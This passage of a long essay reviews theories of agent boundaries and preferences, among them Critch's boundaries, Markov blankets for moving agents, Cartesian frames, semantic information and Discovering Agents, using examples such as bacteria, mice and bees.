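Critch says that the particular set of permitted rules isn't crucial, but this means part (d) could have trivial solutions. If we permit every rule, some rule fits perfectly whenever infiltration is zero, so part (d) adds nothing to the requirement that the environment stay out. For it to add something, we would have to restrict the rules or require that the system's decisions affect whether its boundary lasts.

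### The environment's half of survival

Critch calls the environment's own rule the situation rule. It gives probabilities for the next environment and passive boundary based on the present environment and boundary, without using the viscera. It can be exact only when exfiltration is zero. The system's niche is an environment in which this rule keeps working and which is hospitable enough not to ruin it.

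Survival requires both rules to remain valid, and either side can invalidate the other's. If a pond boils, the membrane of every bacterium in it breaks, whatever the bacteria decide. A colony can also poison the water with its waste. The glider is an extreme case of dependence on the environment. It lasts indefinitely on an empty grid, but nearly all other surroundings destroy it in one update.

In *boundaries vs frames*, Scott Garrabrant describes keeping information inside as maintaining the system's privacy, and stopping outside features from controlling the inside as maintaining its free will. But measuring infiltration alone is not enough to establish free will, because sugar could determine everything a bacterium does by acting on its receptors, and infiltration would still be zero. Infiltration is also not always harmful, since two paramecia may open their membranes to each other to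 exchange DNA.

### Three disagreements with active inference

According to Friston's active inference account, organisms perceive and act in ways that reduce free energy. Critch draws the boundary in almost the same way but, for three reasons, thinks it is a mistake to treat organisms as minimising free energy.

He first argues that many organisms satisfice instead of optimising. A defender of active inference could reply that the theory can represent this by giving every acceptable state the same probability. If a bacterium is equally likely to be at any sugar level above some threshold, all those levels are equally unsurprising, and it has no reason to seek more. This works, but if we can choose the probabilities after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour minimises something. Raja and colleagues made a similar complaint about the free energy principle as a whole.

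Critch also says that a theory of energy minimisation overlooks bargains that let organisms save energy and spend it on other goals. A defender could reply that free energy is a quantity of information, measured in bits, so an organism can reduce it while burning a lot of sugar. They could add that the states an organism expects to be in may include whatever it would spend the saved energy on. Neither reply explains how two organisms would divide the saved energy, so part of the objection remains.

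He still disagrees about why organisms exist. He thinks they last because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise to their models of the world. Nave (2022) similarly argues in *Every body's gotta eat* that autonomous systems cannot survive by minimising prediction error alone. Friston's defenders can answer that "surprise" is defined relative to the states in which an organism normally lives. Dying is surprising in that sense, so avoiding surprise largely coincides with staying alive.

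That answer depends on specifying which states were normal for the organism while it was alive, because a dried-out cell on a microscope slide is extremely predictable. The description error is also a prediction error, though the observer's rather than the organism's, and it has the same weakness, because some rule will describe the dried-out cell very well. Critch can say that the living cell's rule has stopped working, but he then has to specify which rule must last.

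### A rock, a sleeper and a country at war with itself

A rock satisfies most of the definition. Heat from the air reaches its core only through its outer layers, so infiltration is close to zero over short time steps. The rule that the core slowly approaches the surface temperature predicts the core well, and nothing the rock does stops that rule from holding. Critch motivates his definition by observing that systems which make decisions to perpetuate themselves tend to last longer. But durability is poor evidence of decisions, because rocks make no decisions and still outlast bacteria.

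One way to exclude the rock is to replace the system's decisions with different ones and see whether its boundary fails. If we stop a bacterium from repairing its membrane, the membrane eventually leaks. The test excludes the rock and an empty patch of the Game of Life because neither has decisions to replace. This test adds to the definition, and it requires an experiment or a causal model, because a record of what the system did doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

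A sleeping person passes the test. The decision rule takes the state of the viscera as an input, so one rule can predict both stillness during sleep and activity during the day. A loud noise may wake the sleeper, but it enters through the ears, so it counts as perception rather than infiltration. The sleeper's body also keeps breathing and repairing its skin, and the boundary would fail if it stopped. For a patient on a ventilator, the surroundings do some of this work, so the patient's survival depends more on the situation rule.

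A reader commenting on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* raises two cases that are harder to classify: a baby, who acquires boundaries gradually, and a dying person, who loses agency over several years. The two measures can represent such changes because they vary by degree, but they don't set a threshold at which a separate living system begins or ends. The result for a newborn would also depend on whether the period measured includes the months before birth.

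A country in a civil war may have a well-guarded border and little interference from abroad. Its viscera include both armies, and a sufficiently detailed rule could predict the course of the fighting from the state of the two sides. The country would then meet the definition, although nobody would say that it was making a decision. If we permit only rules that serve a single set of preferences, the country probably doesn't meet the definition, though each army might separately. If one region breaks away, the old border no longer separates anything, and the original rule fails with or without that restriction. So we can use the definition to identify when a country has stopped existing in its old form, but we need to restrict the rules to distinguish one decision-maker from two enemies behind the same border.

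### Which parts of a boundary act, and which perceive?

Splitting the boundary into A and P works well for an idealised bacterium whose receptors only sense and whose flagella only act, but real parts often do both. The enzymes that adjust the receptors of *E. coli* let the viscera act directly on the passive boundary. Under the formula this is exfiltration, although nothing has left the cell. We can reduce the problem by dividing each receptor into finer features, counting the site where sugar binds as passive and the chemical tags that the enzymes attach as active.

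Garrabrant, commenting on Critch's post, objects to classifying every feature as either active or perceptive, since some seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. He would define the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest containing all the information from the environment. The two could then overlap. He also thinks of the whole boundary as belonging to both the agent and the environment.

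Critch replies that his definition requires only that the viscera *primarily* control the active features and that the environment *primarily* control the passive ones. He suggests using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to decide which side has more control. Each player's credit is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the players could join.

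Suppose a pore in the membrane opens only when a signal from inside and a signal from outside are both present. Critch doesn't specify how to measure control, but one natural choice is the information each signal gives about whether the pore opens.

| How often each signal is present | Credit to the inside | Credit to the outside | Leak if the pore is active | Leak if the pore is passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
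| Both half the time | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Inside half the time, outside 90% of the time | 0.83 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.90 bits |

When the outside signal is nearly always present, the inside signal usually determines whether the pore opens. It gives us 0.76 bits of information about the pore if we learn it first and 0.90 bits if we learn it after the outside signal, an average of 0.83. The pore therefore belongs to the active boundary. Classifying it as active results in some infiltration, because the environment still has some influence on it, but classifying it as passive would result in much more exfiltration.

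This agreement arises because what each signal adds when we learn it second is exactly the leak that results from assigning the pore to the other side. With control measured this way, assigning the pore by Shapley value always gives the smaller leak, which is a good argument for Critch's suggestion. But the smaller leak may still be large, and the Shapley values tie when both signals are present half the time.

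The assignment also depends on the surroundings. The pore works the same way in both rows of the table, but it is clearly active only where the outside signal is common. If the inside signal became the common one, the pore would become passive even if the membrane stayed the same. Garrabrant found the idea interesting but a little too approximate for his taste. The idea also requires someone to have already divided the boundary into features such as pores and receptors, and Critch acknowledges that how to do this is still an open question.

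## What if the agent moves, or the world comes without given parts?

A swimming bacterium's boundary is even harder to divide into features, because the features don't stay in one place. In 2023 Abram Demski published Sam Eisenstat's argument that, for this reason, an agent's boundary can't be a Markov blanket.

### An agent that turns left or right

The argument concerns causal graphs of the physical world, with one node for each region of space at each moment. A blanket in such a graph is a set of nodes that the modeller fixes before knowing what happens in any of them. If an agent sits still, the modeller can use the nodes around its position at every moment. If it moves in a known direction at a steady speed, as a glider does on an empty grid, the set of nodes can shift along with it.

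But most agents move in response to what they encounter. Suppose a cell starts in a middle region and senses sugar, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. One step later, the cell is in the region on the side where the sugar was, and the other region holds only water. We have to decide which of the two later nodes to put inside the blanket.

| Nodes inside the blanket | If the cell goes left | If the cell goes right |
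|---|---|---|
| Left region | The cell | Only water |
| Right region | Only water | The cell |
| Both regions | The cell and some water | The cell and some water |
| Neither region | Nothing | Nothing |

No choice of regions puts the whole cell inside and all the water outside in both cases. Including every region the cell might reach means including more water over time. If the cell moves one region left or right at each step, it could be in any of eleven regions after ten steps, so a blanket certain to contain it must also contain ten regions of water.

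Waiting to see which way the cell goes doesn't help us find its blanket, because conditional independence is a property of the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. Once we know every value, no variable gives us new information about another, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket.

We could instead build the graph with a node that stands for the cell wherever it happens to be. Drawing the blanket would then be easy, but only because whoever built the graph had already found the cell. (Algorithms that relabel particles as they move don't need a fixed set of nodes, but they work out the labels from a record of where everything went.)

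### Blankets that travel with the agent

John Wentworth, another writer on the theory of agents, replied that this definition of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, even if that variable is not a node in the graph. The temperature of a person's skin, for example, doesn't belong to any fixed region of space, but a full description of the world determines it. For the cell, we could define "the sugar at the surface" as the concentration on the left if the cell went left, and on the right otherwise.

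Demski accepted the reply and added a note to his argument saying he had wrongly assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. According to Demski, Eisenstat was also somewhat satisfied, but thought the reply raised further questions.

Wentworth still thought part of the argument was right. He said we would presumably have to know where the agent is before we could know which variables form the blanket. Demski disagreed, because knowing the temperature of someone's skin doesn't tell you where the skin is. That is true, but nobody could calculate the temperature from a description of every region without a rule for finding the skin. If we hope to use blankets to discover agents, that rule is most of what we need to find.

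Location can also affect whether the inside and outside are independent. Suppose the cell picks its direction by an internal coin flip and stores the result, and a second cell records which way the first one went. The water is the same on both sides, so conditions at the first cell's surface are the same whichever way it goes. Even given those conditions, the first cell's memory and the second cell's record share one bit of information. To make the inside and outside independent, the blanket would also have to include the first cell's location, or the movement of the flagella that took it there.

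Critch's definition allows this, because his features can depend on the state of the whole world. A modeller could list sugar concentrations by their distance from the cell and treat the cell's position as a feature of the environment. The flagella would change this position, and information about it would reach the viscera only through the receptors.

Wentworth's reply also creates a problem with cause and effect. The arrows in a causal graph show which parts of a blanket carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards. A variable calculated from many nodes doesn't automatically have arrows of its own, and Demski pointed out that Critch needs arrows to distinguish inputs from outputs.

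One reader suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with a rule that translates each intervention in the simpler model into a physical intervention. For example, "warm the cell's surface" would mean warming the left region if the cell is there and the right region if it isn't. We could trust the arrows in the simpler model if both models always predicted the same effects for such interventions. We would have to establish this for each system, since many simplified descriptions leave out something that affects the result.

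Biehl and Polani's earlier approach uses spatiotemporal patterns instead of fixed sets of nodes. Each pattern consists of some variables at particular places and times, together with their values. For example, the patterns "middle, then left" and "middle, then right" begin in the same way and then occupy different places.

Biehl uses pairs like this to define actions. In his models, only the transition probabilities determine what happens, so an entity can't cause its own next state. He therefore compares the entity with others that could have occurred in its place. If two entities occupy the same variables but with different values, the difference is a "value action", such as a cell staying still and changing its chemistry. If they occupy different variables, it is an "extent action", such as turning left instead of right. This makes movement part of the definition of action. But someone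 must first decide which patterns count as entities, and Biehl's definitions work for any choice.

### Dividing objects or dividing possibilities

All these proposals start with a world already divided into regions or other basic variables. In *boundaries vs frames*, Garrabrant asks how to describe an agent without assuming such a division. In his terms, a "boundary" divides the world's objects into an inside and an outside, and a "frame" divides the world's possible states into independent factors.

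Three switches, each on or off, have eight possible states together. If a boundary puts one switch inside and two outside, the numbers of switches add (1 + 2 = 3). The matching frame has two possible inside states and four possible outside states, and these numbers multiply (2 × 4 = 8).

Every boundary gives us a frame in this way, but some frames don't come from a boundary. Suppose there are only two switches. We can describe their state by saying whether the first is on and whether the two match. All four combinations are possible, so this is a valid frame. But we can't get it by putting one switch inside and the other outside, because "whether they match" isn't the state of either switch.

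Garrabrant usually prefers frames because the world doesn't come with a list of objects, and any list we use could be wrong. He also says that if we start with objects, half the problem is already solved. He admits this argument is weaker than it sounds, because identifying basic objects and grouping them are different kinds of tasks.

An organism can be described fairly well as a physical object. This works less well for a gene, an idea or an algorithm, which can have copies in many places, or for an organism whose surroundings contain an accurate prediction of what it will do. Critch discusses a similar case in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*: under functional decision theory, an agent should treat every system that runs the same decision procedure as "itself". Critch says this moves the boundary problem from physical space into the space of possible algorithms, where one still has to separate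 an algorithm's inputs and outputs from its internal workings.

Critch agreed with Garrabrant's distinction but not his vocabulary. He wanted "boundary" to include social boundaries, which often don't follow the way the world separates into particles. He claimed we can often express them as Markov blankets in a more abstract space. He proposed calling divisions of objects "parts" and divisions of possibilities "factors", so a boundary could be either. In these terms, the surface of a moving cell is a factor, because no fixed part of space corresponds to it.

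Garrabrant agreed completely and said he wasn't happy with his own terms either. This settled the vocabulary question, but neither of them had a general way to find the right factors.

### What an agent can ensure and what it can observe

Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, published in 2020, starts with options instead of objects. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that takes one member of each set and returns a possible world. For example, the agent may take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the environment may produce rain or sun.

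| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave the umbrella | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure that something is true if some row contains only worlds where it is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. If the agent can do both, it controls it. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't ensure that it gets wet, because without the umbrella it still stays dry if the sun shines. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

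This agent can't observe rain either. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe whether something is true if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the thing is true and the second when it is false. To observe rain, this agent would need the option "take the umbrella only if it rains", which isn't in the table.

If we add that option, along with "take the umbrella only if it's sunny", the agent can observe rain but still can't influence it. It also controls whether the statement "the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains" is true.

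An agent can never observe something it controls. To observe whether it had taken the umbrella, it would need an option to leave the umbrella if it takes the umbrella and take it if it leaves it, which is impossible.

Garrabrant also considers a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. This adds a column in which every option leads to the same world. The agent then controls nothing, because it can neither rule out that world nor bring it about. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. By the definition, it can also observe the meteor, since all its options have the same result if the meteor strikes. This makes sense if "observe" means only that choices can depend on something, though it is a strange way to talk about seeing.

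Cartesian frames can easily represent the moving cell. The modeller has to supply the options, "go left" and "go right", but doesn't have to specify which regions the cell occupies. However, the mathematics would work just as well for a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. We could also swap the agent and the environment in any frame and get another valid frame, as with Hutter's loop. Cartesian frames therefore help us work out what an agent can do once we have decided to treat something as an agent, but they give no criterion for making that decision.

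### Deriving an interface from a grid

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) take the parts of the world as given and derive an agent's interface from them. Their world has countably many locations, each holding one of a finite set of symbols. Every location follows the same rule, which depends only on a limited neighbourhood, and the world can carry out any computation. The Game of Life is an example.

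They place an agent's internal state in a finite set of locations. The set's boundary consists of the other locations whose present state we need to calculate the set's next state. For one square in the Game of Life, the boundary is its eight neighbours. To calculate the square's state k updates ahead, we need the (2k + 1)² − 1 squares around it, which is 24 for two updates and 440 for ten.

The agent also has input locations, output locations, and rules for updating its internal state and producing outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if its input locations are exactly the boundary for some number of updates, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard reinforcement learning model of a world that an agent can see only in part. The central step is showing that, over those updates, the agent's next internal state depends only on its present internal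 state and its inputs, so the rest of the world can influence it only through the inputs. In this case, the separation that Hutter stipulated between the agent's private tape and its environment follows from the world's rules.

The number of updates matters because the world may need several to simulate one step of the agent's computation. The agent then can't perceive or respond to events as quickly as they happen. The agent also needs a minimum number of locations, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small details.

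This result doesn't solve the problem of moving agents, because the agent's internal state stays in the same locations. The theorem also doesn't determine which locations to choose, because every finite region of such a world has a boundary in this sense, including an empty patch of the Game of Life. We can derive the agent's interface only after someone has picked out its internal state, inputs and outputs.

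### A boundary between levels

Ohmura and colleagues propose a model in which the body and the environment belong to the same lower level, which several agents can share. A separate law on a higher level distinguishes an agent, and they identify this law with the "I" that initiates actions. In this model, the boundary that matters for agency is therefore not the one between the body and its surroundings.

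The higher level contains strings of symbols, which affect the lower level as follows:

1. The symbols specify an equation, such as XY = YX, which requires two operations to give the same result in either order. Neural networks carry out the operations X and Y.
2. The system applies each side of the equation to an input and measures the difference between the results as an error.
3. Feedback on the lower level adjusts the networks to reduce the error, until the system settles into a steady state.
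4. The higher-level law changes the symbols, and so the equation. This can create a new error, which starts the lower level changing again.

Ohmura and colleagues use step 4 to explain how an action can begin inside the agent. In their model, the symbols can change before the activity of the neurons does. They argue that an average of neural activity couldn't start an action this way, because it can change only when the activity of the neurons changes at the same time.

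They also object to models that treat the agent and the environment as two similar machines, because such models don't show what is special about the agent. Their own model distinguishes the levels by their laws, with the higher level changing in discrete steps and the lower level continuously. The model can handle a moving body because the boundary doesn't depend on where the body is.

This may not avoid the problem of physical boundaries, though, because a real system has to store the symbols somewhere. If some neurons in a brain store them, we could redescribe the boundary between levels as a boundary between those neurons and everything else. The agent must also be able to change its symbols in response to experience. In the equations, the higher-level law depends only on the current symbols and one other variable, so that variable would have to carry whatever the agent learns through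 its senses. The higher level would then have an interface with the lower one, and we would have to explain where that interface lies.

### Does a boundary need a clock?

Critch describes the world as a sequence of complete states, which assumes a single time order for all events. He says he knowingly left out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doesn't think this makes his concept of boundaries useless. In a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Garrabrant disagrees with starting from such a sequence. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about screening-off, so a theory of boundaries shouldn't take time for granted. But in *boundaries vs frames* he says it is better to use a simple notion of time and say something interesting about boundaries than to say nothing.

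His concern comes partly from decision theory. *Saving Time* (2021), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes time as causality and aims to save it from the causal loops that some decision problems create. Suppose someone reliably predicts your choice and fills a box based on that prediction before you choose. If you reason as though your choice determines the prediction, a later event seems to control an earlier one.

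Wentworth has a more practical objection, based on computers that run several processes at once. *Against Time in Agent Models* gives an example in which one process changes a database entry from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to a stored copy. A second process reads the entry and writes that value to the same copy. If the second process reads "foo" before the change but writes it after the first process has finished, the copy will wrongly contain "foo".

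The steps within each process have a definite order, but the first step of the second process may come before or after either step of the first. If we try to put all three steps on one timeline by calling unordered steps simultaneous, that step must be simultaneous with both steps of the first process, which is impossible because those two happen one after the other. Wentworth therefore uses a partial order, in which some events come before others but some pairs have no order. A causal graph can represent this, and he suggests treating the agent as a section of the graph with a Markov blanket as its boundary. He calls this "not-quite-right", but a good place to start.

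A reader points out that the order can depend on what we count as a single event. Suppose X and Y both start at 0. One program sets X to 1 and then reads Y, while another sets Y to 1 and then reads X. However we interleave these four steps, at least one program should read 1. On some computers, both can read 0, because writing a value is not a single, instantaneous event.

Assuming a single clock is probably harmless for a bacterium, because light crosses the cell in less than a hundred-trillionth of a second, far faster than any of the chemistry that matters for swimming. The assumption is more doubtful for an agent with widely separated parts, or one whose environment can predict its choices.

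Cartesian frames don't represent time, but Garrabrant shows how to recover some of the order of events from them. Suppose Alice plays White in chess, and her options are complete strategies for the game. She can't observe Bob's first move in the sense defined above, because she would need to be able to base all her choices on it, and she makes her first move before he replies. If we treat her first move as part of the environment, Bob's first move becomes observable for the rest of her choices. We can repeat this for each of her later moves. Each time, Alice controls less of the game and observes more of it, which gives us a "before" and an "after".

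## Do preferences follow from having a boundary?

Garrabrant's frames describe what an agent can do but not what it wants. Several theorists try to derive an agent's preferences from its boundary. A cell that stopped repairing its membrane would soon cease to exist, so some states seem better for it than others, independently of any observer. Barandiaran and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they make normativity a condition for agency. But it takes a further argument to show that the cell prefers the states that keep it going.

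### Preferring what one expects

In active inference, a system's preferred states are the ones it expects to occupy. It acts to keep its surprise (−log₂ of the probability it assigns to a state) low.

Suppose a bacterium expects to be in rich water with probability 0.8 and in poor water with probability 0.2. Rich water then has a surprise of 0.32 bits and poor water 2.32 bits. If running gives a 0.7 chance of rich water and tumbling gives even odds, the average surprise is 0.92 bits for running and 1.32 for tumbling, so the cell should run. (The full theory also gives credit to actions that reduce uncertainty, which this example leaves out.)

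This is the same calculation as the one with utilities of 3 for rich water and 1 for poor water, where running scored 2.4 and tumbling 2.0. Running and tumbling differ by 0.4 in both cases because each surprise equals 3.32 minus the corresponding utility. We can translate any utility function over a finite list of outcomes by making each outcome's expected probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Active inference can therefore represent almost any preference, but we still have to explain why the cell expects rich water 80% of the time.

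If we take the expectation to be how often the cell is in each state, we can derive preferences from the cell's own behaviour, but we often get the wrong ones. In a pond with little sugar, a bacterium may spend 90% of its life in sugar-poor water while swimming towards sugar the whole time. Sugar-poor water would then be its least surprising state, and so its preferred one. Someone who has been in pain for years also expects more pain, but does not prefer it.

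The other answer is that evolution, learning or an engineer built in the expectation. De Vries (2026) argues in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that an organism has reason to keep its prior expectations because forgetting what has sustained its survival is undesirable. This fits the bacterium better, since its ancestors survived by finding sugar. But then the preference comes from the cell's ancestry, and a newly assembled cell with an equally good membrane need not share it.

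### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose that a system's correlations with its surroundings matter to it only if it needs them to keep existing. They test a correlation by scrambling it and checking whether the system's viability drops.

They measure viability as minus the entropy (the average surprise) of the system's state, because few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A cell whose state is very uncertain is therefore almost certainly dead. A system with low entropy can still be dead, though, if it is in the wrong state.

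Their main example is an agent looking for food in a row of five squares:

1. The food is equally likely to be in any square. The agent starts in the middle, at square 3, and knows where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about its environment.
2. At each step the agent moves towards the square where it believes the food is, and eats if it comes within one square of it. If it hasn't eaten after five steps, it dies. Death adds 100 bits of entropy, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive.
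3. To scramble the information completely, one gives the agent a random belief. If the food is in square 2, 3 or 4, the agent can still eat at once. If the food is at one end, which happens 40% of the time, the agent reaches it only if its belief takes it in that direction, which happens two times in five. The other 24% of agents starve. Viability after five steps is 22.1 bits lower than before.
4. Finally, one looks for the largest amount of scrambling that does no harm. The agent doesn't need to distinguish squares 2, 3 and 4. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and that takes 1.37 bits.

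Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these 1.37 bits semantic information. The remaining 0.95 bits are a correlation that makes no difference to the agent's survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried an agent that moves away from the food. It too has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but scrambling now helps it, and the information is worth −13.7 bits of viability. They welcome this result because meaningful information should be able to mislead. The implications for preferences are less clear. The agent could be described as wanting food and pursuing it badly, or as wanting to avoid food and succeeding. Calling it mistaken assumes that it ought to want to survive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function.

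### Sorting starting states by who survives

McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, also start from survival, but they ask which initial states lead to it. The modeller writes equations for how an organism changes and sets limits beyond which it is dead. The method divides all initial states into regions according to whether the organism lives and, if it dies, which limit it crosses first.

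Their simplest cell contains two molecules, each of which speeds up the production of the other. With their parameter values, the amounts M₁ and M₂ change at these rates:

- dM₁/dt = 1.12 × M₂³ / (64 + M₂³) − 0.05 M₁
- dM₂/dt = 0.24 × M₁³ / (64 + M₁³) − 0.05 M₂

The first term in each line is production and the second is decay. The cell dies if either amount falls below 0.1, and bursts if their sum exceeds 20. It has one stable living state, at about M₁ = 13.8 and M₂ = 4.7.

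| Starting M₁ | Starting M₂ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Settles into the stable state |
| 10 | 9 | Bursts |
| 2 | 1 | Runs short of M₂ |
| 0.2 | 1 | Runs short of M₁ |

The cell in the second row would have reached the stable state if its wall could have held a little more. An ordinary analysis covers only where the equations lead in the long run, so it would count this cell as a survivor. McShaffrey and Beer instead find the point where a cell's path touches the upper limit without crossing it, then run the equations backwards from there to trace the line between starting states that lead to bursting and those that lead to survival. A million simulated cells fell into the regions the method predicts. With two cells, the regions also show which one dies first and whether the other then survives.

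Such a map shows which states are dangerous. If we assume that survival is better than death, it also gives a crude ranking, but it doesn't show whether bursting is worse than starving. The modeller also chose the limits of 0.1 and 20, whereas Beer's earlier work on the glider derived the limits of survival from the pattern's own organisation.

McShaffrey and Beer then let the cell move. One food becomes more plentiful to the right and the other to the left, and the cell heads for whichever food makes the molecule it has less of. The researchers wrote this rule, which we could naturally call the cell's preference, into the model separately from the limits. A cell that always headed for the wrong food would have exactly the same limits but would die from more starting states. So we can use the limits to judge whether a cell's preferences are good for it, but not to find out what they are.

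### Rocks, bees and pianists

If a thing's preferred states are just the states it usually occupies, then a rock that lasts for millions of years prefers to stay in one piece, and nobody thinks it does. We could even map the conditions in which a rock survives by choosing a temperature at which it cracks as the limit.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a better answer. If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will crumble within a year as would have anyway, so their correlations with their surroundings do almost nothing to help them last. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean for an hour. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would often starve if we moved them to different forests, because they would no longer know where to look.

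This test excludes rocks but also admits some things that are just as passive. Suppose a sculptor puts ice statues in freezing gardens and wax statues in warm ones. If we shuffle the statues, half of the ice ones melt, so the match between statue and garden has positive value even though the statues do nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this problem with a second measure, which counts only the information a system picks up over time beyond what its own state already implies. A bacterium following sugar picks up a great deal of this information, while the statues pick up none because an ice statue is always in a freezing garden.

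Honeybees raise a different problem because they usually die after stinging a mammal. If we scrambled what the guard bees know about where a bear is, they would sting less and live longer, so by this measure the information harms them. But the colony might then lose its food and young, so the same information is good for it.

One reply is that the colony is the real agent. That explains why the sting exists, but the bee, not the colony, saw the bear and attacked it. The same bee also uses information about flowers to feed itself, and it would be odd to move the boundary each time it does something different. We could instead appeal to natural selection and say that bees sting because colonies with stinging workers left more descendants. Philosophers similarly say that a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at such spots fed its ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this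 approach because they want a theory that depends only on what a system does now and would apply to things that never evolved, so they can't use natural selection to explain the bee.

Human preferences are even less closely tied to survival. A pianist may care a great deal about how to end a recital, and someone may want a forest to be standing long after their death. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that staying alive is nearly always necessary for getting whatever else one wants, so viability is the minimal part that almost all utility functions share. This is plausible for the pianist, who can't perform if she is dead, but it fails entirely for someone who would die to save the forest. Even for the pianist, it doesn't help predict which ending she will choose, since she will survive either. By their measure, most of what she knows about music is meaningless, because scrambling it would not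 shorten her life.

Active inference can handle all these cases, since we can model the pianist as strongly expecting the ending she likes. But we would have to know what she likes first. The theories based on survival derive some preferences from the system itself, but too few, whereas active inference can represent every preference because the modeller supplies them.

### Changing the consequences

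We could instead look for preferences first and use them to locate the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U):

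D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, and going left gives a 0.3 chance, so the mouse goes right.

The algorithm's input doesn't specify that D is a decision or that U is what the mouse wants. The algorithm treats the rule behind each variable as a further variable that an experimenter can change. These rules are the mouse's policy for D, the chance of slipping for X, and the likely position of the cheese for U. The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for instance through repeated trials.

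| What the experimenter changes | Does the mouse's policy change? |
|---|---|
| The cheese is now usually on the left | Yes |
| The mouse now usually slips | Yes |
| The mouse now usually slips, but its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese | No |
| The cheese is now usually on the left, but the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes | No |

The mouse responds to slipping only while its position affects its chance of getting cheese, so it cares about its position merely as a means. But nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so the mouse can't be responding to the cheese for the sake of a later effect. This response also disappears once the mouse's choice makes no difference, which shows that the mouse was responding because of what its choice could achieve.

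Kenton and colleagues call a link that passes both tests terminal. Here the only terminal link runs from the rule for the cheese to the rule for the mouse's choice. The algorithm labels the variable at the start of a terminal link a utility and the variable at its end a decision. The position gets neither label, so it is a chance variable. The algorithm therefore uses the same link to identify what the mouse controls and what it wants, and it can't assign either label without the other.

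This approach handles the pianist, since she would practise differently if practising affected her playing differently, and the algorithm doesn't require utilities to relate to survival. It also shifts some boundaries. A thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same might be true of a bacterium. If sugar became poisonous, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations selection would favour cells that stopped. The bee, too, might count as an agent only together with the evolutionary process that gave it a sting.

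The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If we leave out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the mouse's utility, as though it liked the right-hand square itself. The algorithm can also merge agents. In a game where a person and a robot share a single utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error.

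Their proof that the algorithm finds the right graph also assumes that agents always maximise expected utility. Critch thinks many organisms accept anything good enough. A mouse satisfied with a 30% chance of cheese would keep going right even after the cheese had moved to the left, so the experiment in the first row of the table would miss it.

### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Assuming that agents maximise also hides a deeper problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018. To explain an agent's behaviour, we need both a reward, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which describes how it turns wants into actions, but we can't separate the two by observing behaviour alone.

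Suppose one mouse values cheese at 1 and picks the action with the highest expected reward, while another values cheese at −1 and picks the action with the lowest.

| | Going right | Going left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheese, picks the highest | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Hates cheese, picks the lowest | −0.7 | −0.3 | Right |

Further experiments wouldn't tell the two mice apart, because however we change the ice or the cheese, the two minus signs cancel and both mice do the same thing. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* would label the cheese as the utility in both cases. It can detect that the mouse's behaviour depends on cheese, but concluding that the mouse likes cheese requires assuming that the mouse is a competent planner.

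The first description is simpler than the second by only two minus signs, which is a very small difference on which to base a claim about what something wants. A mouse with backwards plans would also survive just as well as the other mouse, because the two behave identically and so eat the same amount of cheese. Survival is therefore evidence for the first description only if we already assume that mice tend to want what is good for them.

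That assumption is usually reasonable for food. It implies that the agent that fled its food made a mistake, which may well be right. But it also implies that every sting by the bee is a mistake, which is much harder to believe. We might do better by examining how the animal works inside, for example by finding a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. But our reason for calling that signal reward rather than punishment would again be partly that the animal repeats the behaviour.

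### Boundaries as a way of finding candidates

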